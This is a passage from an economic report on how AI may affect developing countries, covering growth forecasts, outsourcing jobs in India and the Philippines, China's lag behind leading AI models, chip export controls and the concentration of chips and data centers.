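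Cerutti and colleagues first estimate each country's productivity gain from its exposure to AI, its access to the technology and its preparedness, an index that covers infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation. They then put these gains into a model of the world economy that includes trade and investment. In the model, world output after ten years is between 1.3 and nearly 4 percent higher than it would otherwise have been. Advanced economies gain roughly twice as much as low-income countries. If poorer countries have limited access to AI, the American gain is more than three times that of low-income countries. Better preparation narrows the gap but doesn't close it.

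The UN Development Programme (UNDP) is more optimistic about growth but more worried about how it will be distributed. Its *The Next Great Divergence*, which covers Asia and the Pacific, says AI could add around 2 percentage points to annual growth once people use it widely. It also warns that poorer countries may adopt AI more slowly while being more vulnerable to the disruption it causes. Philip Schellekens (2025), the agency's chief economist for the region, gives the Philippines and Vietnam as examples of countries where workers may lose jobs and governments can't afford to retrain them.

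The table converts the forecasts into totals over ten years. They are only roughly comparable, because some measure productivity and others output.

| Forecast | Where | Added over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | United States | 0.7% |
| Cerutti and colleagues | United States | 1.9% to 5.6% |
| OECD work cited by Chaar and colleagues | OECD and G20 countries with weak complements | 0.5% to 3% |
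| World Bank | Advanced economies | 1% to 26% |
| World Bank, highest scenario | Emerging and developing economies | 8% |
| UNDP | Asia and the Pacific | 22% |

The World Bank is more hopeful than the IMF economists about how much poorer countries could gain from AI, but it also thinks AI will probably widen the gap between countries. In its highest scenario, AI raises annual growth from 1.2 to 3.6 percent in advanced economies and from 4.1 to 4.9 percent in emerging and developing ones. The poorer group would still grow faster, but by 1.3 percentage points instead of 2.9. These rates are for total output, and population is growing faster in poorer countries, so their income per person would catch up even more slowly. The Bank gives the rates as averages for the 2020s, but most of the decade is over, so they make more sense as estimates of what ten years of AI could add.

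Businesses in poorer countries expect more from AI than the economists do. Firms in the six developing countries that the World Bank surveyed thought AI would most likely raise their output by 11 percent in three years with the same number of workers, compared with 7 percent among American firms. These are guesses, and the firms in developing countries were less certain of theirs. Their average estimate ranged from 2 percent if AI develops slowly to 21 percent if quickly.

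### Adoption is the main disagreement

Forecasts for any one country differ because economists choose different values for exposure, adoption and the gain per task. Adoption matters most for the gap between rich and poor countries, because the gain per task seems to be similar in both and exposure differs much less than use does. The World Bank calculates that exposure is about three times as high in high-income countries as in low-income ones, compared with the 36-fold gap in ChatGPT use among people online.

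Combining the forecasts shows that a low-income country's gain from AI depends heavily on its adoption rate. If low exposure leaves it with 60 percent of the rich countries' gain at equal adoption rates, it can reach half their gain, as in the IMF model, only if its adoption rate is about five sixths of theirs. At a tenth of their adoption rate, it gets only 6 percent of their gain. Chaar and colleagues doubt that preparedness indexes are a good guide to adoption in the poorest countries, because a lack of electricity or literacy can rule out AI use altogether. Based on current usage, the IMF's two-to-one ratio looks too favorable to low-income countries, though it would be more realistic if they caught up quickly.

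The World Bank also considers adoption the most important unknown. In its fastest scenario, the share of people using AI in low- and middle-income countries grows nearly twentyfold by 2035, while even rapid technical progress raises these countries' exposure to AI only about fourfold. But growth that large requires a starting share below 5 percent, and the Bank counts only ChatGPT users. Microsoft's broader estimate for the Global South was already 16 percent in 2026, and from that level use could grow only about sixfold before reaching everyone. The Bank's comparison therefore exaggerates how much more adoption matters than exposure, though adoption still matters a great deal.

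### Has AI already overtaken the forecasts?

Researchers built the main exposure measures in 2023 and 2024, when language models mostly answered one request at a time. Agents can now carry out long programming and office tasks on their own, so those measures probably understate how exposed office work is. The measures are less out of date for farm work, which is still mostly manual.

Acemoglu's forecast now looks too low. The World Bank cites a study finding that AI had made American labor productivity outside farming 2.2 percent higher in 2026 than forecasters expected in January 2020. Acemoglu predicted a gain less than a third as large over a decade, although he used a somewhat different measure of productivity. AI's effect is hard to separate from everything else that has happened since 2020, but the study's estimate would have to be much too high for Acemoglu's figure to be right.

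Adoption has also been faster than in the slowest scenario in OECD estimates for the largest rich economies. In that scenario, AI spreads at the pace electricity did, and American adoption rises by 23 percent in ten years. By 2026, 24 percent of American firms with at least five workers already used agents or AI-automated processes, although AI's share of the work is lower.

This progress raises the likely gains in rich countries, but it is still unclear whether poor countries will keep up. A more capable model does little for a village without electricity, and lower prices help people who are already online. Output as good as the first ChatGPT's cost about $20 per million tokens in 2022 and a few cents by 2024.

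Robots could change the forecasts more than better chatbots would. The World Bank estimates that if AI becomes able to do routine manual work, more than half of jobs in low- and middle-income countries could be exposed to it by 2035, compared with a quarter in the scenario the bank considers most likely. Farms and factories could then gain more from AI, but cheap factory labor would become less valuable.

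### Growing by selling office work

Most countries that became rich in the past two centuries moved large numbers of people from farms into factories. Exporting manufactured goods takes machinery, ports and good roads, while exporting office services takes only a building with reliable power and internet, and educated people who speak the customer's language. An American bank can hire people in Manila to answer its calls, or a company in Bangalore to maintain its software, for much less than it would pay at home.

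India and the Philippines used this route to build large export industries without first becoming major manufacturers. In the Philippines, IT and business services employed about 1.9 million people and brought in $40 billion in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). That is about $21,000 per worker. India's industry is larger and does more software work. Its trade association, Nasscom, estimated that it had revenue of about $283 billion and employed 5.8 million people in the year to March 2025.

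These industries employ only about 4 percent of working Filipinos and 1 percent of working Indians, and most of the jobs require a good education. But the jobs pay well by local standards and bring in foreign currency. Similar work was also growing elsewhere. The World Bank finds that between 2012 and 2023, the sectors most exposed to AI increased their share of employment in low- and middle-income countries by 2.5 percentage points.

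Low wages let India and the Philippines enter the market, much as they let America enter in the model of Brezis and colleagues. AI weakens that advantage, because it no longer matters that a Filipino worker costs less than an American if software can answer a call for even less.

AI could also bring these countries more work. According to Fortune (2026), an early AI translation tool on eBay raised international exports by 17.5 percent, and the economist Emma Harrington thinks something similar may now be happening with labor. A customer service agent in Manila with good translation software could help customers in Japan or Germany. The World Trade Organization estimates that AI could increase world trade by more than a third by 2040.

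Exchange rates could reduce these gains. Cerutti and colleagues find that AI could weaken rich countries' currencies by making services such as health care and education cheaper there. A weaker dollar would make Indian workers more expensive for American customers, even if wages in rupees stayed the same.

### Why revenue and jobs can move apart

In a hypothetical example, an outsourcing company employs 100 people to answer a foreign client's calls. It then adopts an AI system that lets 75 people do the same work and passes some of the savings on to the client.

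| | Before AI | With AI, same amount of work | With AI, a third more work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | 100 | 75 | 100 |
| Revenue | $2.0 million | $1.7 million | $2.27 million |
| Wages | $0.8 million | $0.6 million | $0.8 million |
| AI fees | 0 | $0.1 million | $0.13 million |
| Left for other costs and profit | $1.2 million | $1.0 million | $1.33 million |

The company needs a third more work to keep all its staff. If it finds only a fifth more, revenue rises slightly to $2.04 million, but employment falls to 90. Export revenue can therefore grow while the number of jobs shrinks.

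The fees for AI probably go abroad, and much of the profit may too, because many of the large outsourcing companies are foreign. So a country can keep its clients and still earn less from each call.

### Jobs and hiring so far

Call center employment is now shrinking worldwide. Revelio Labs, a workforce data company, reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) that employment was 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. It had fallen year over year for eight straight quarters, and the latest drop was the steepest. Before that, no quarter since 2009 had ended with a year-over-year fall. The decline began in high-income countries. In middle-income countries, call center employment used to move with other office jobs, but since ChatGPT's release it has stalled or declined while those other jobs have kept growing.

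Few people who leave call centers move into those better office jobs. Only 10.8 percent of those who change jobs in middle-income countries move into technical support, software, data or similar work, where median pay is 7 to 13 percent higher. Half go into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money.

In the Philippines, however, the industry is still growing. Its contact centers and business process companies added about 60,000 workers in 2025, bringing the total to 1.68 million, according to its trade association. In October 2026 the call center operator TP opened its 29th site in the country, adding more than 1,000 jobs (Macayan, 2026, *TP opens 29th Philippine site in Pasay, adding 1,000+ jobs*). Revelio Labs reports that TP also aims to save €150 million to €170 million a year through AI and other cost cuts.

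Both sets of figures can be right. Companies may be closing call centers in rich countries and moving some of the remaining work to cheaper ones, so the Philippines could grow for a while even as the global market shrinks. The Philippine figures also stop at the end of 2025, and the global decline has accelerated since then. The sources also have weaknesses, since Revelio Labs relies heavily on online professional profiles and a trade association has an interest in reporting good news.

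The Philippine industry has lowered its employment target. It originally aimed to employ 2.5 million people by 2028, which would take growth of about 9.6 percent a year. Its revised best case is 2.14 million, or about 4 percent a year, close to the 3.7 percent it reported for 2025. As the economist J.C. Punongbayan argues in The Straits Times, the first target may have been too high, so the cut doesn't prove that AI has reduced demand. American proposals to discourage companies from moving call centers abroad could also be making clients cautious.

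In India's IT industry, revenue was already growing faster than employment before the latest AI agents were released. Nasscom estimated that revenue rose by about 5 percent in the year to March 2025 while the workforce grew by about 2 percent. In July 2025 the country's largest IT company, Tata Consultancy Services, announced that it would cut about 12,000 jobs, 2 percent of its staff. Its chief executive blamed a skills mismatch rather than AI.

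Evidence from across South Asia suggests that young office workers are most at risk. A World Bank (2026) presentation reports that rapid AI adoption in the region's outsourcing industry came with a surge in exports and with job losses among younger workers with upper-middle skill levels. In other World Bank research, monthly job listings fell by about 20 percent in the white-collar occupations that were most exposed to AI and that it can readily replace. Across all firms, greater exposure was associated with a drop of only about 1.6 percent in job postings after ChatGPT's release. The drop was larger at the local branches of multinational companies, which can move work between countries more easily.

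Since ChatGPT's release, Indian and other South Asian suppliers have also gained American customers faster when supplier and customer are both in sectors more exposed to AI, according to the World Bank's *South Asia Economic Update, October 2026* (2026). The Bank's count of business relationships doesn't measure how much these customers pay or how many jobs they support.

The losses don't yet extend to developing countries in general. A study of online job postings in 84 economies found that ChatGPT's release clearly reduced postings in high-income countries for jobs that AI can replace, but found no clear effect elsewhere. The World Bank attributes the difference partly to lower AI adoption there, but warns that the data cover poorer countries badly and that the effect could grow as more of their firms adopt AI.

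### Countries that hoped to follow

India and the Philippines are latecomers in income but incumbents in outsourcing. They have clients, experienced managers and large companies that can move into harder work, such as financial analysis or supervising AI systems. Egypt, Jordan and Morocco, which have tried to become regional centers for exported services, have fewer of these advantages.

A new entrant usually starts with simple work, such as resetting passwords or answering questions about bills, and takes on harder work as its staff gain experience. AI is best at those simple tasks. The chief executive of TaskUs, another outsourcing company, expects AI agents to cut the cost of customer support by 25 to 50 percent. New entrants in other countries could therefore lose the simple work before they are good enough to compete for the harder work.

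Individual workers face the same problem. Punongbayan recommends paid apprenticeships to replace the simple jobs where beginners used to learn. Employers may hesitate to pay for them because a trained worker can leave for a competitor, so governments may have to share the cost.

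## Chinese AI developers and the distance to the leaders

China builds its own AI models, while India and the Philippines mostly use foreign ones. China is therefore the main test of whether a latecomer can catch up in making AI as well as using it. When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, no Chinese company had a chatbot to match it. Four years later, the best Chinese open-weight model is about three months behind the best American models that the public can use.

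### From Ernie Bot to Kimi

Baidu, China's largest search company, presented its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 with a prerecorded demonstration, and its share price fell the same day. Other Chinese developers started from American work. The start-up 01.AI, for example, based its first model on the design of Meta's Llama.

DeepSeek changed many people's view of Chinese AI. Liang Wenfeng, who runs a Chinese hedge fund called High-Flyer, founded it in 2023. In January 2025 the company released R1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. OpenAI had shown four months earlier, with a preview of its o1 model, that working this way makes models much better at mathematics and programming, but kept the training method secret. DeepSeek published R1's weights and described how it had trained the model. The release wiped about $1 trillion off American technology stocks, according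 to *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026).

Other strong Chinese models followed R1. The Beijing start-up Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025. CAISI, a testing center in the US Commerce Department, judged it the most capable Chinese model at that time and noted that a growing number of Chinese companies were building models nearly as good. Moonshot's next major model, Kimi K3, followed in July 2026 with 2.8 trillion parameters. *Kimi K3*, from the newsletter Interconnects, contrasts the R1 and K3 breakthroughs: DeepSeek adopted a new idea very quickly, while Moonshot did well at the known work of scaling up data, algorithms and computing. Gul counts three American companies at the frontier and dozens of strong Chinese ones behind them.

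### How far behind

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures how many days each open-weight model lags behind proprietary ones. He counts from the day a publicly available proprietary model first reached the same score on a combined index of tests to the day the open model's weights came out.

| Open-weight model | Developer's country | Weights published | Days behind |
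|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | United States | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | China | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | November 2026 | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | United States | December 2026 | 175 |

The Chinese models have moved closer to the leaders, but an American open-weight model was almost as close in 2024. The bigger change is that China now makes the best open-weight models, which are about three months ahead of the best American one.

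After a release, the lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on November 4 and 93 days behind on December 3. If a developer is L months behind at each release and releases a model every R months, its average lag is

L + R/2.

A developer that is two months behind at each release and releases every six months is therefore five months behind on average.

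Other measures give longer lags. The research group Epoch AI found that from 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed American ones by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months. Every model at the frontier in that period was American. Epoch AI puts the average lag for open-weight models from any country at four months since January 2026. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind.

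The choice of tests explains part of the disagreement. Dborin (2026) extended the trend of one popular index in *Prediction* and found that the gap between open and closed models would close on December 3, 2026. He didn't believe this result, because the average lag across 18 tests had stayed just under five months and much of the apparent progress was in coding. On December 3, Raschka still measured a lag of three months.

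Chinese models have been weaker at hacking. In a joint British and American test, Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent, while top American models averaged 76.2 percent (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind on such tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025 (AISI, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*).

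Newspapers often give the gap as a percentage instead. It was 2.7 percent in Stanford's 2026 AI Index, according to Caixin Global (2026). *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 9 percent in May 2026 and 6 percent in June. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, gave a figure of about 3 percent. Such figures depend on the scale of the test and can make a gap look trivial. If one model answers 98 percent of questions correctly and another 95 percent, they are 3 points apart, but the second makes two and a half times as many mistakes.

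A lag in months can also be expressed as a difference in ability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares models by the length of the programming tasks they can complete with a 50% success rate, measured in human working time. Open models reach a given length about 4.4 months after closed ones, and the length that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. The best closed models can therefore handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open models can (2^(4.4/5.5) ≈ 1.74). If the length doubled every three months instead, the same lag would mean tasks 2.8 times as long.

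All these comparisons use publicly available models, but the leading American laboratories have stronger ones that they have not released. Anthropic, for instance, limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations in April 2026 and opened a model of the same class to everyone in June. Measuring the Chinese lag from June understates it by about two months. Chinese companies may hold models back too, but when they publish weights soon after finishing a model, their public models are closer to their best ones. The distance between the best American and Chinese models is probably longer than three months, but nobody outside the companies knows by how much.

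### Why following can cost less than leading

A follower can spend less because the leader has already shown what is possible. Suppose a leader tries ten ideas at $50 million each and only one works. The leader has spent $500 million, while a follower who learns which idea worked can spend $50 million. Researchers publish many of their methods, and even when they don't, a finished product reveals something about what works. For example, the preview of OpenAI's o1 showed DeepSeek and others that it was worth training models to write out long reasoning before answering.

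Waiting also makes a given level of ability cheaper. Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better methods halve the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months, although the true figure could be anywhere from five to 14. After t months, a developer needs a share

2^(−t/8)

of the original computing. For a follower seven months behind, that is about 55 percent. Epoch AI's estimates of training compute show how large the savings can become.

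| Model | Released | Training compute (GPT-4 = 1) | Epoch AI's capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 1 | 126 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 0.19 | 139 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 24 | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.1 | 150 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 0.2 | 145 |

Kimi K2 Thinking came within two points of xAI's Grok 4 with less than a hundredth of the computing. The computing figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 are speculative, but even if they were several times too high, the Chinese models would still have used much less.

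A follower can also train its model on a better model's answers, which developers call distillation. DeepSeek tested this with two copies of a mid-sized version of Alibaba's model Qwen. It trained one by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, and that copy solved 47 percent of the problems on an American mathematics competition. The other copy, trained on solutions written by DeepSeek's R1 model, solved 73 percent.

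DeepSeek was copying its own model there, but American companies accuse Chinese developers of copying theirs. Anthropic said in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents found increasingly sophisticated ways of using American models' output, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). It is unclear how much this has contributed to the Chinese models. Distillation can't explain the engineering that went into training them so cheaply. It also needs a better model to learn from, so it helps a follower catch up more than overtake.

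### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

DeepSeek reported that training V3, the model underlying R1, took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s. It put the cost at $5.576 million, assuming each chip rents for $2 an hour. Training on 2,048 chips took about 57 days.

The figure is credible for what it covers. By a standard rule, training takes about 6 × N × D calculations, where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and D is the number of training tokens. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its training therefore took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations, which H800s can do in the reported time.

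But the $5.6 million covers only the final training run. DeepSeek stated that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments, and it also excludes salaries and the cost of serving users. Buying the 2,048 chips at, say, $30,000 each would have cost about $61 million. DeepSeek later disclosed that the extra training that turned V3 into R1 cost another $294,000, again excluding the research behind it.

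Many commentators compared the $5.6 million with the more than $100 million that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said GPT-4 had cost. But GPT-4 came out 21 months before V3. If the computing needed for a given ability halves every eight months, ordinary progress would have cut the cost of a $100 million run to about $16 million by then. DeepSeek beat that trend by a factor of perhaps three. CAISI found in 2025 that DeepSeek's models lagged American models in cost of use as well as performance. Kimi K3 cost $0.94 per task in tests by the company Artificial Analysis, only slightly less than the $1.04 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the programmer Simon Willison (2026).

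### Was China a latecomer?

In late 2022, China was behind in language models, advanced chips and average income, so it fit the definition of a latecomer. But it already had most of the complements. About 47 percent of the world's top AI researchers had earned their undergraduate degrees there, according to the think tank MacroPolo, although many of them worked in the United States. In 2015, researchers at a Microsoft laboratory in Beijing invented residual networks, a design that almost every large model now uses.

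China also had more than a billion internet users and large technology companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, that could pay for AI out of existing profits. Alibaba promised in February 2025 to invest about $53 billion in AI and cloud computing over three years. China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, so power is less of an obstacle to new data centers. DeepSeek began with High-Flyer's money and roughly 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips, which the fund had bought before Washington restricted their sale to China.

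China entered through something like Pérez's early window with the right complements in place, so its success gives little encouragement to countries without them. Its experience also fits Gerschenkron's theory in one respect, because its developers had fewer good chips than the leader and substituted for them by working harder to use each one efficiently.

### What chip controls have done

In October 2022 the United States banned sales to China of Nvidia's best AI chips, the A100 and H100. Nvidia then designed the H800 for China, which calculates about as fast as the H100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly. DeepSeek wrote software to work around the slower connections. The United States banned the H800 a year later and has since both tightened and loosened the rules.

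Critics of the controls can point to the lag, which has not grown since 2022 and by most measures has shrunk. Some also argue that a shortage of chips forced Chinese engineers to become efficient. That may be true, but DeepSeek published its methods, so American companies can use them on many more chips.

Chinese developers have said that the controls hurt. Liang told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that DeepSeek's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. Replacing Nvidia's chips has also been difficult. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had delayed a model after failing to train it on Huawei chips, and had gone back to Nvidia's for training.

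The shortage may be worse for running models than for training them. DeepSeek reported that on one day in February 2025 it used an average of 1,814 H800s to serve its users, nearly as many as it had used to train V3. At $2 per chip per hour, that cost about $87,000 a day, so 64 days of service at that rate would cost as much as the training run. Earlier that month, DeepSeek had stopped selling extra credit to business customers because it was short of servers. A company can train a good model with a few thousand chips, but it needs far more to sell the model to hundreds of millions of people, especially if they use agents that work for hours. Publishing the weights partly solves this problem, because customers abroad can run the model on their own chips.

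Chinese companies have also rented computing in other countries. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department introduced a rule restricting this, while OpenAI and Anthropic made it harder to train on their models' output. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes these measures as attacks on two tactics that Chinese developers have long relied on. The measures are already delaying models such as GLM-5.5, from the Beijing company Z.ai, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026).

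Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). By the formula above, a developer that stayed two months behind at each release would be eight months behind on average with a 12-month gap, instead of five with a six-month gap. China's overall lag would grow less, because its companies release models at different times. Moonshot might also find other chips.

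The controls have probably limited how many large models Chinese companies train and how many customers they serve, without stopping them from following the leaders closely. Nobody can observe how close they would be with unlimited chips. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in early November, so the model provides little evidence about the effect of the new rule.

### What open weights do for other countries

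Microsoft estimated DeepSeek's share of the chatbot market in late 2025 at 56 percent in Belarus, 49 percent in Cuba and 43 percent in Russia, where American services are restricted or hard to get. DeepSeek had few users in Israel or South Korea, where people already had good alternatives. Microsoft's estimate of 89 percent for China is doubtful, since ByteDance's chatbot Doubao is also very popular there.

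Most of these people use DeepSeek's own app, which gives them no more control than ChatGPT would. Downloads are a better sign of how many developers use the weights, though a download may not lead to a product. Researchers from MIT and Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, found that Chinese models made up about 17 percent of downloads in the year to August 2025, slightly more than American models.

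Some governments have built on Chinese models. AI Singapore, a state-funded program, makes Sea-Lion, a model for Southeast Asian languages. It based earlier versions on models from Google and Meta, and in November 2025 it released one based on Alibaba's Qwen. A university in Abu Dhabi also used Qwen as the base for K2 Think, a model for mathematics and science. Both projects avoided the most expensive part of training and spent their money on what their users needed.

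Running the largest models still takes a lot of hardware. The memory a model needs is roughly

number of parameters × bytes per parameter.

Compressed to half a byte per parameter, Kimi K3 needs 1.4 terabytes of memory, or at least 18 chips with 80 gigabytes each. At $30,000 a chip, that comes to $540,000 before servers, electricity and staff. A hospital that asks a few hundred questions a day could not justify that expense. With the same compression, a model with 32 billion parameters, the size of the Qwen model that AI Singapore adapted, needs 16 gigabytes and fits on one chip.

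Users can instead rent a large open model from a cloud company. They depend on that company's data center, but any provider may offer the same model, so they can switch if the price rises. Mozilla found in September 2026 that the best open model cost about 60 percent as much as the leading closed one and scored three points lower on Artificial Analysis's index.

Open weights have other limits. CAISI warned of censorship and security weaknesses in DeepSeek's models, and a country that adapts one may inherit them. Mozilla examined 16 well-known open releases and found that none disclosed enough about its training data to meet the standard definition of open source. Countries that rely on Chinese weights can keep using the models already published, because developers can't take them back, but they can't be sure of getting later ones. Alibaba, for example, offered Qwen3-Max only through its own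 service.

### Smaller national projects

The United Arab Emirates had money and cheap energy but few AI researchers, so it hired them from abroad. The Technology Innovation Institute, a state laboratory in Abu Dhabi, released Falcon 40B in May 2023, and the model briefly led Hugging Face's ranking of open models. In September the institute released Falcon 180B, which it had trained on up to 4,096 chips rented from Amazon.

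Training Falcon 180B took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ calculations, by the rule for training compute (6 × 180 billion parameters × 3.5 trillion tokens). Fifteen months later, DeepSeek used slightly less compute to train V3, a far better model. The UAE got close to the leaders for a few months with money and rented chips, but to stay there it would have had to keep improving its methods and spend more each year. The institute has since concentrated on smaller models, including some for Arabic.

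India has many more engineers. In April 2025 its government chose Sarvam AI, a start-up in Bangalore, to build a national model and promised it 4,096 H100 chips for six months. That is about 18 million chip-hours, more than six times what DeepSeek reported using to train V3. A month later Sarvam released a model it had adapted from one by the French company Mistral, and critics mocked it for attracting only a few hundred downloads in two days. In February 2026 Sarvam presented two models it had trained from scratch, the larger with 105 billion parameters.

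Sarvam designed its two models for Indian languages and for spoken conversation, which many Indians find easier than typing. Neither competes with Kimi K3, but that may be the wrong test for them. Whether training them from scratch was worth the cost depends on how much better they are than an adapted Qwen or Llama would have been. Switzerland had a clearer reason to start from scratch. A public consortium there trained a model on public supercomputers and, Mozilla notes, published the data and training code along with the weights, so others can check how it was made, which they could not have done with an adapted Chinese or American model.

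## Who owns the chips, data centers and leading models

Chinese developers have stayed within months of the leaders despite having far fewer chips. Most other latecomers are also short of chips, and they lack the engineers and money that Chinese developers have. Pessimists therefore expect most of the gains from AI to stay with the companies that already own the chips and data centers, and argue that several mechanisms help those companies extend their lead.

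### Chips

At several steps in making an advanced AI chip, one or two companies have almost no competition. ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuit patterns, and each machine costs at least $220 million, according to the World Bank. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Nvidia in the United States designed the chips that provide more than 60 percent of the world's AI computing power.

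Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the three months to October 25, 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier. Of every $100 in sales, about $25 covered the cost of the products and $8 covered research and other operating expenses. The remaining $67 was operating profit, which suggests that competitors put little pressure on its prices.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei, the main Chinese chip designer, will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. By 2028 the figure could be around 1 percent if Huawei can't get foreign memory chips.

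Some of today's incumbents in chips were latecomers a few decades ago. When Taiwan's government helped found TSMC in 1987, average income there was about a quarter of the American level, and the company's technology was behind that of American and Japanese manufacturers. Malaysia, which has assembled and tested chips for decades, is now trying to make a similar advance. Its first domestically designed AI chip came from SkyeChip in August 2025. Machines for making older types of chip cost between $5 million and $90 million, so a middle-income country has a better chance of starting with these.

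Having a large share of the raw materials doesn't bring the same rewards. In 2025, the Democratic Republic of Congo mined 52 percent of the world's tantalum, a metal used in advanced chips, yet it remains one of the world's poorest countries. Guinea has the largest reserves of bauxite, an ore that yields gallium as a by-product when processed. But China produces 99 percent of the world's gallium, partly because other countries with bauxite lack the capacity to process it.

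### Data centers

Five American companies expected to spend up to $828 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, most of it for AI, according to *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

| | Expected capital spending in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion |
| Alphabet (Google) | up to $205 billion |
| Microsoft | about $170 billion |
| Meta | up to $145 billion |
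| SpaceX | up to $88 billion |

The World Bank's projection of more than $750 billion includes Oracle instead of SpaceX. The first four companies in the table spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84 percent more than a year earlier (Fitzgerald 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*).

Years of such spending have given these companies most of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of it at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), while all Chinese companies together had just over 5 percent. The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and computing power rented abroad.

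How concentrated data centers are by country depends on what one counts. Computer Weekly's *IDCA datacentres report* covers data centers of every kind, including those that store email and run websites. It puts world capacity at 67.7 gigawatts, with 29.2 in the United States, 8.5 in China, 5.5 in Germany, 2.0 in the UK and 1.7 in Japan. Epoch AI has estimated the computing power of large AI chip clusters by location.

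| | United States | China | Everywhere else |
|---|---|---|---|
| All data centers, by power capacity (2026) | 43% | 13% | 44% |
| Clusters of AI chips, by performance (May 2025) | about 75% | 15% | about 10% |

Microsoft estimated in 2025 that the United States and China had 86 percent of the world's data center capacity. That looks too high for ordinary data centers, though it is close to the figure for AI clusters. Electricity use supports a lower estimate for the United States, where facilities accounted for nearly 40 percent of data centers' power demand in 2025, according to McCarthy, a reporter at Canary Media.

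High-income countries had 77 percent of the capacity in shared commercial data centers in June 2025, while low-income countries had less than 0.1 percent, according to the World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* (2025).

### Models and applications

More companies compete in models than in advanced chips. The World Bank counts at least 94 companies that developed foundation models, the general-purpose models underlying many applications, between 2018 and 2024. But Microsoft found that only seven countries had a model among the world's top 200: the United States, China, France, South Korea, the UK, Canada and Israel. Poleg found that the United States and China account for nearly all the computing used to train the largest models.

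The share of notable new models that developers release openly has also fallen, from about 56 percent in 2020 to about 40 percent in 2025. Meta, whose Llama models many latecomers adapted, launched its recent Muse Spark as a closed model.

Applications are the least concentrated layer. On GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, India has more AI activity than any rich country except the United States. India's large population partly explains this, but its programmers evidently don't need to own a data center to build things with AI.

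Google now works in every layer of the AI industry, from chips to applications, and Nvidia has agreed to buy the model-sharing website Hugging Face, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

A company can avoid paying Nvidia's profit margin by designing its own chips, but only a very large company can afford to do so. Suppose Nvidia charges $30,000 for a chip that costs $7,500 to make, and that designing an equally good one costs $2 billion. The company would save $22,500 per chip, so it would have to use about 89,000 chips to recover the design cost. Google could use many times that number, but a university or a small country's government would do better to pay Nvidia's price.

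### Spreading a fixed cost

If training a model costs $5 billion, a developer with a billion users has to recover $5 from each, and one with 20 million users has to recover $250. In general, the cost per user is

F/n + v,

where F is the cost of training, n is the number of users and v is the cost of serving one user. If serving a user costs $20 a year and the model lasts a year, the larger developer can break even at $25 and the smaller one only at $270.

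OpenAI has around a billion users and planned to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). About half of its 2025 computing spending went to research and training, or about $8 per user.

A developer with 20 million users could match the leader's training cost of $5 per user by spending only $100 million. Followers such as DeepSeek have built good models for such sums. Size is therefore much more of an advantage to a company that wants to be first than to one that is content to be some months behind.

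Chip factories benefit from practice as well as size. As a factory makes more chips, its engineers learn to waste fewer of them, much as practice raises output in the model of Brezis and colleagues. A new factory has to compete with factories whose engineers already have that experience.

### Data from users

A developer can learn from its users where its model fails. If programmers keep rejecting the same kind of suggestion, for example, the developer can train the next version to avoid such suggestions. The better model may attract more users, who then provide more data.

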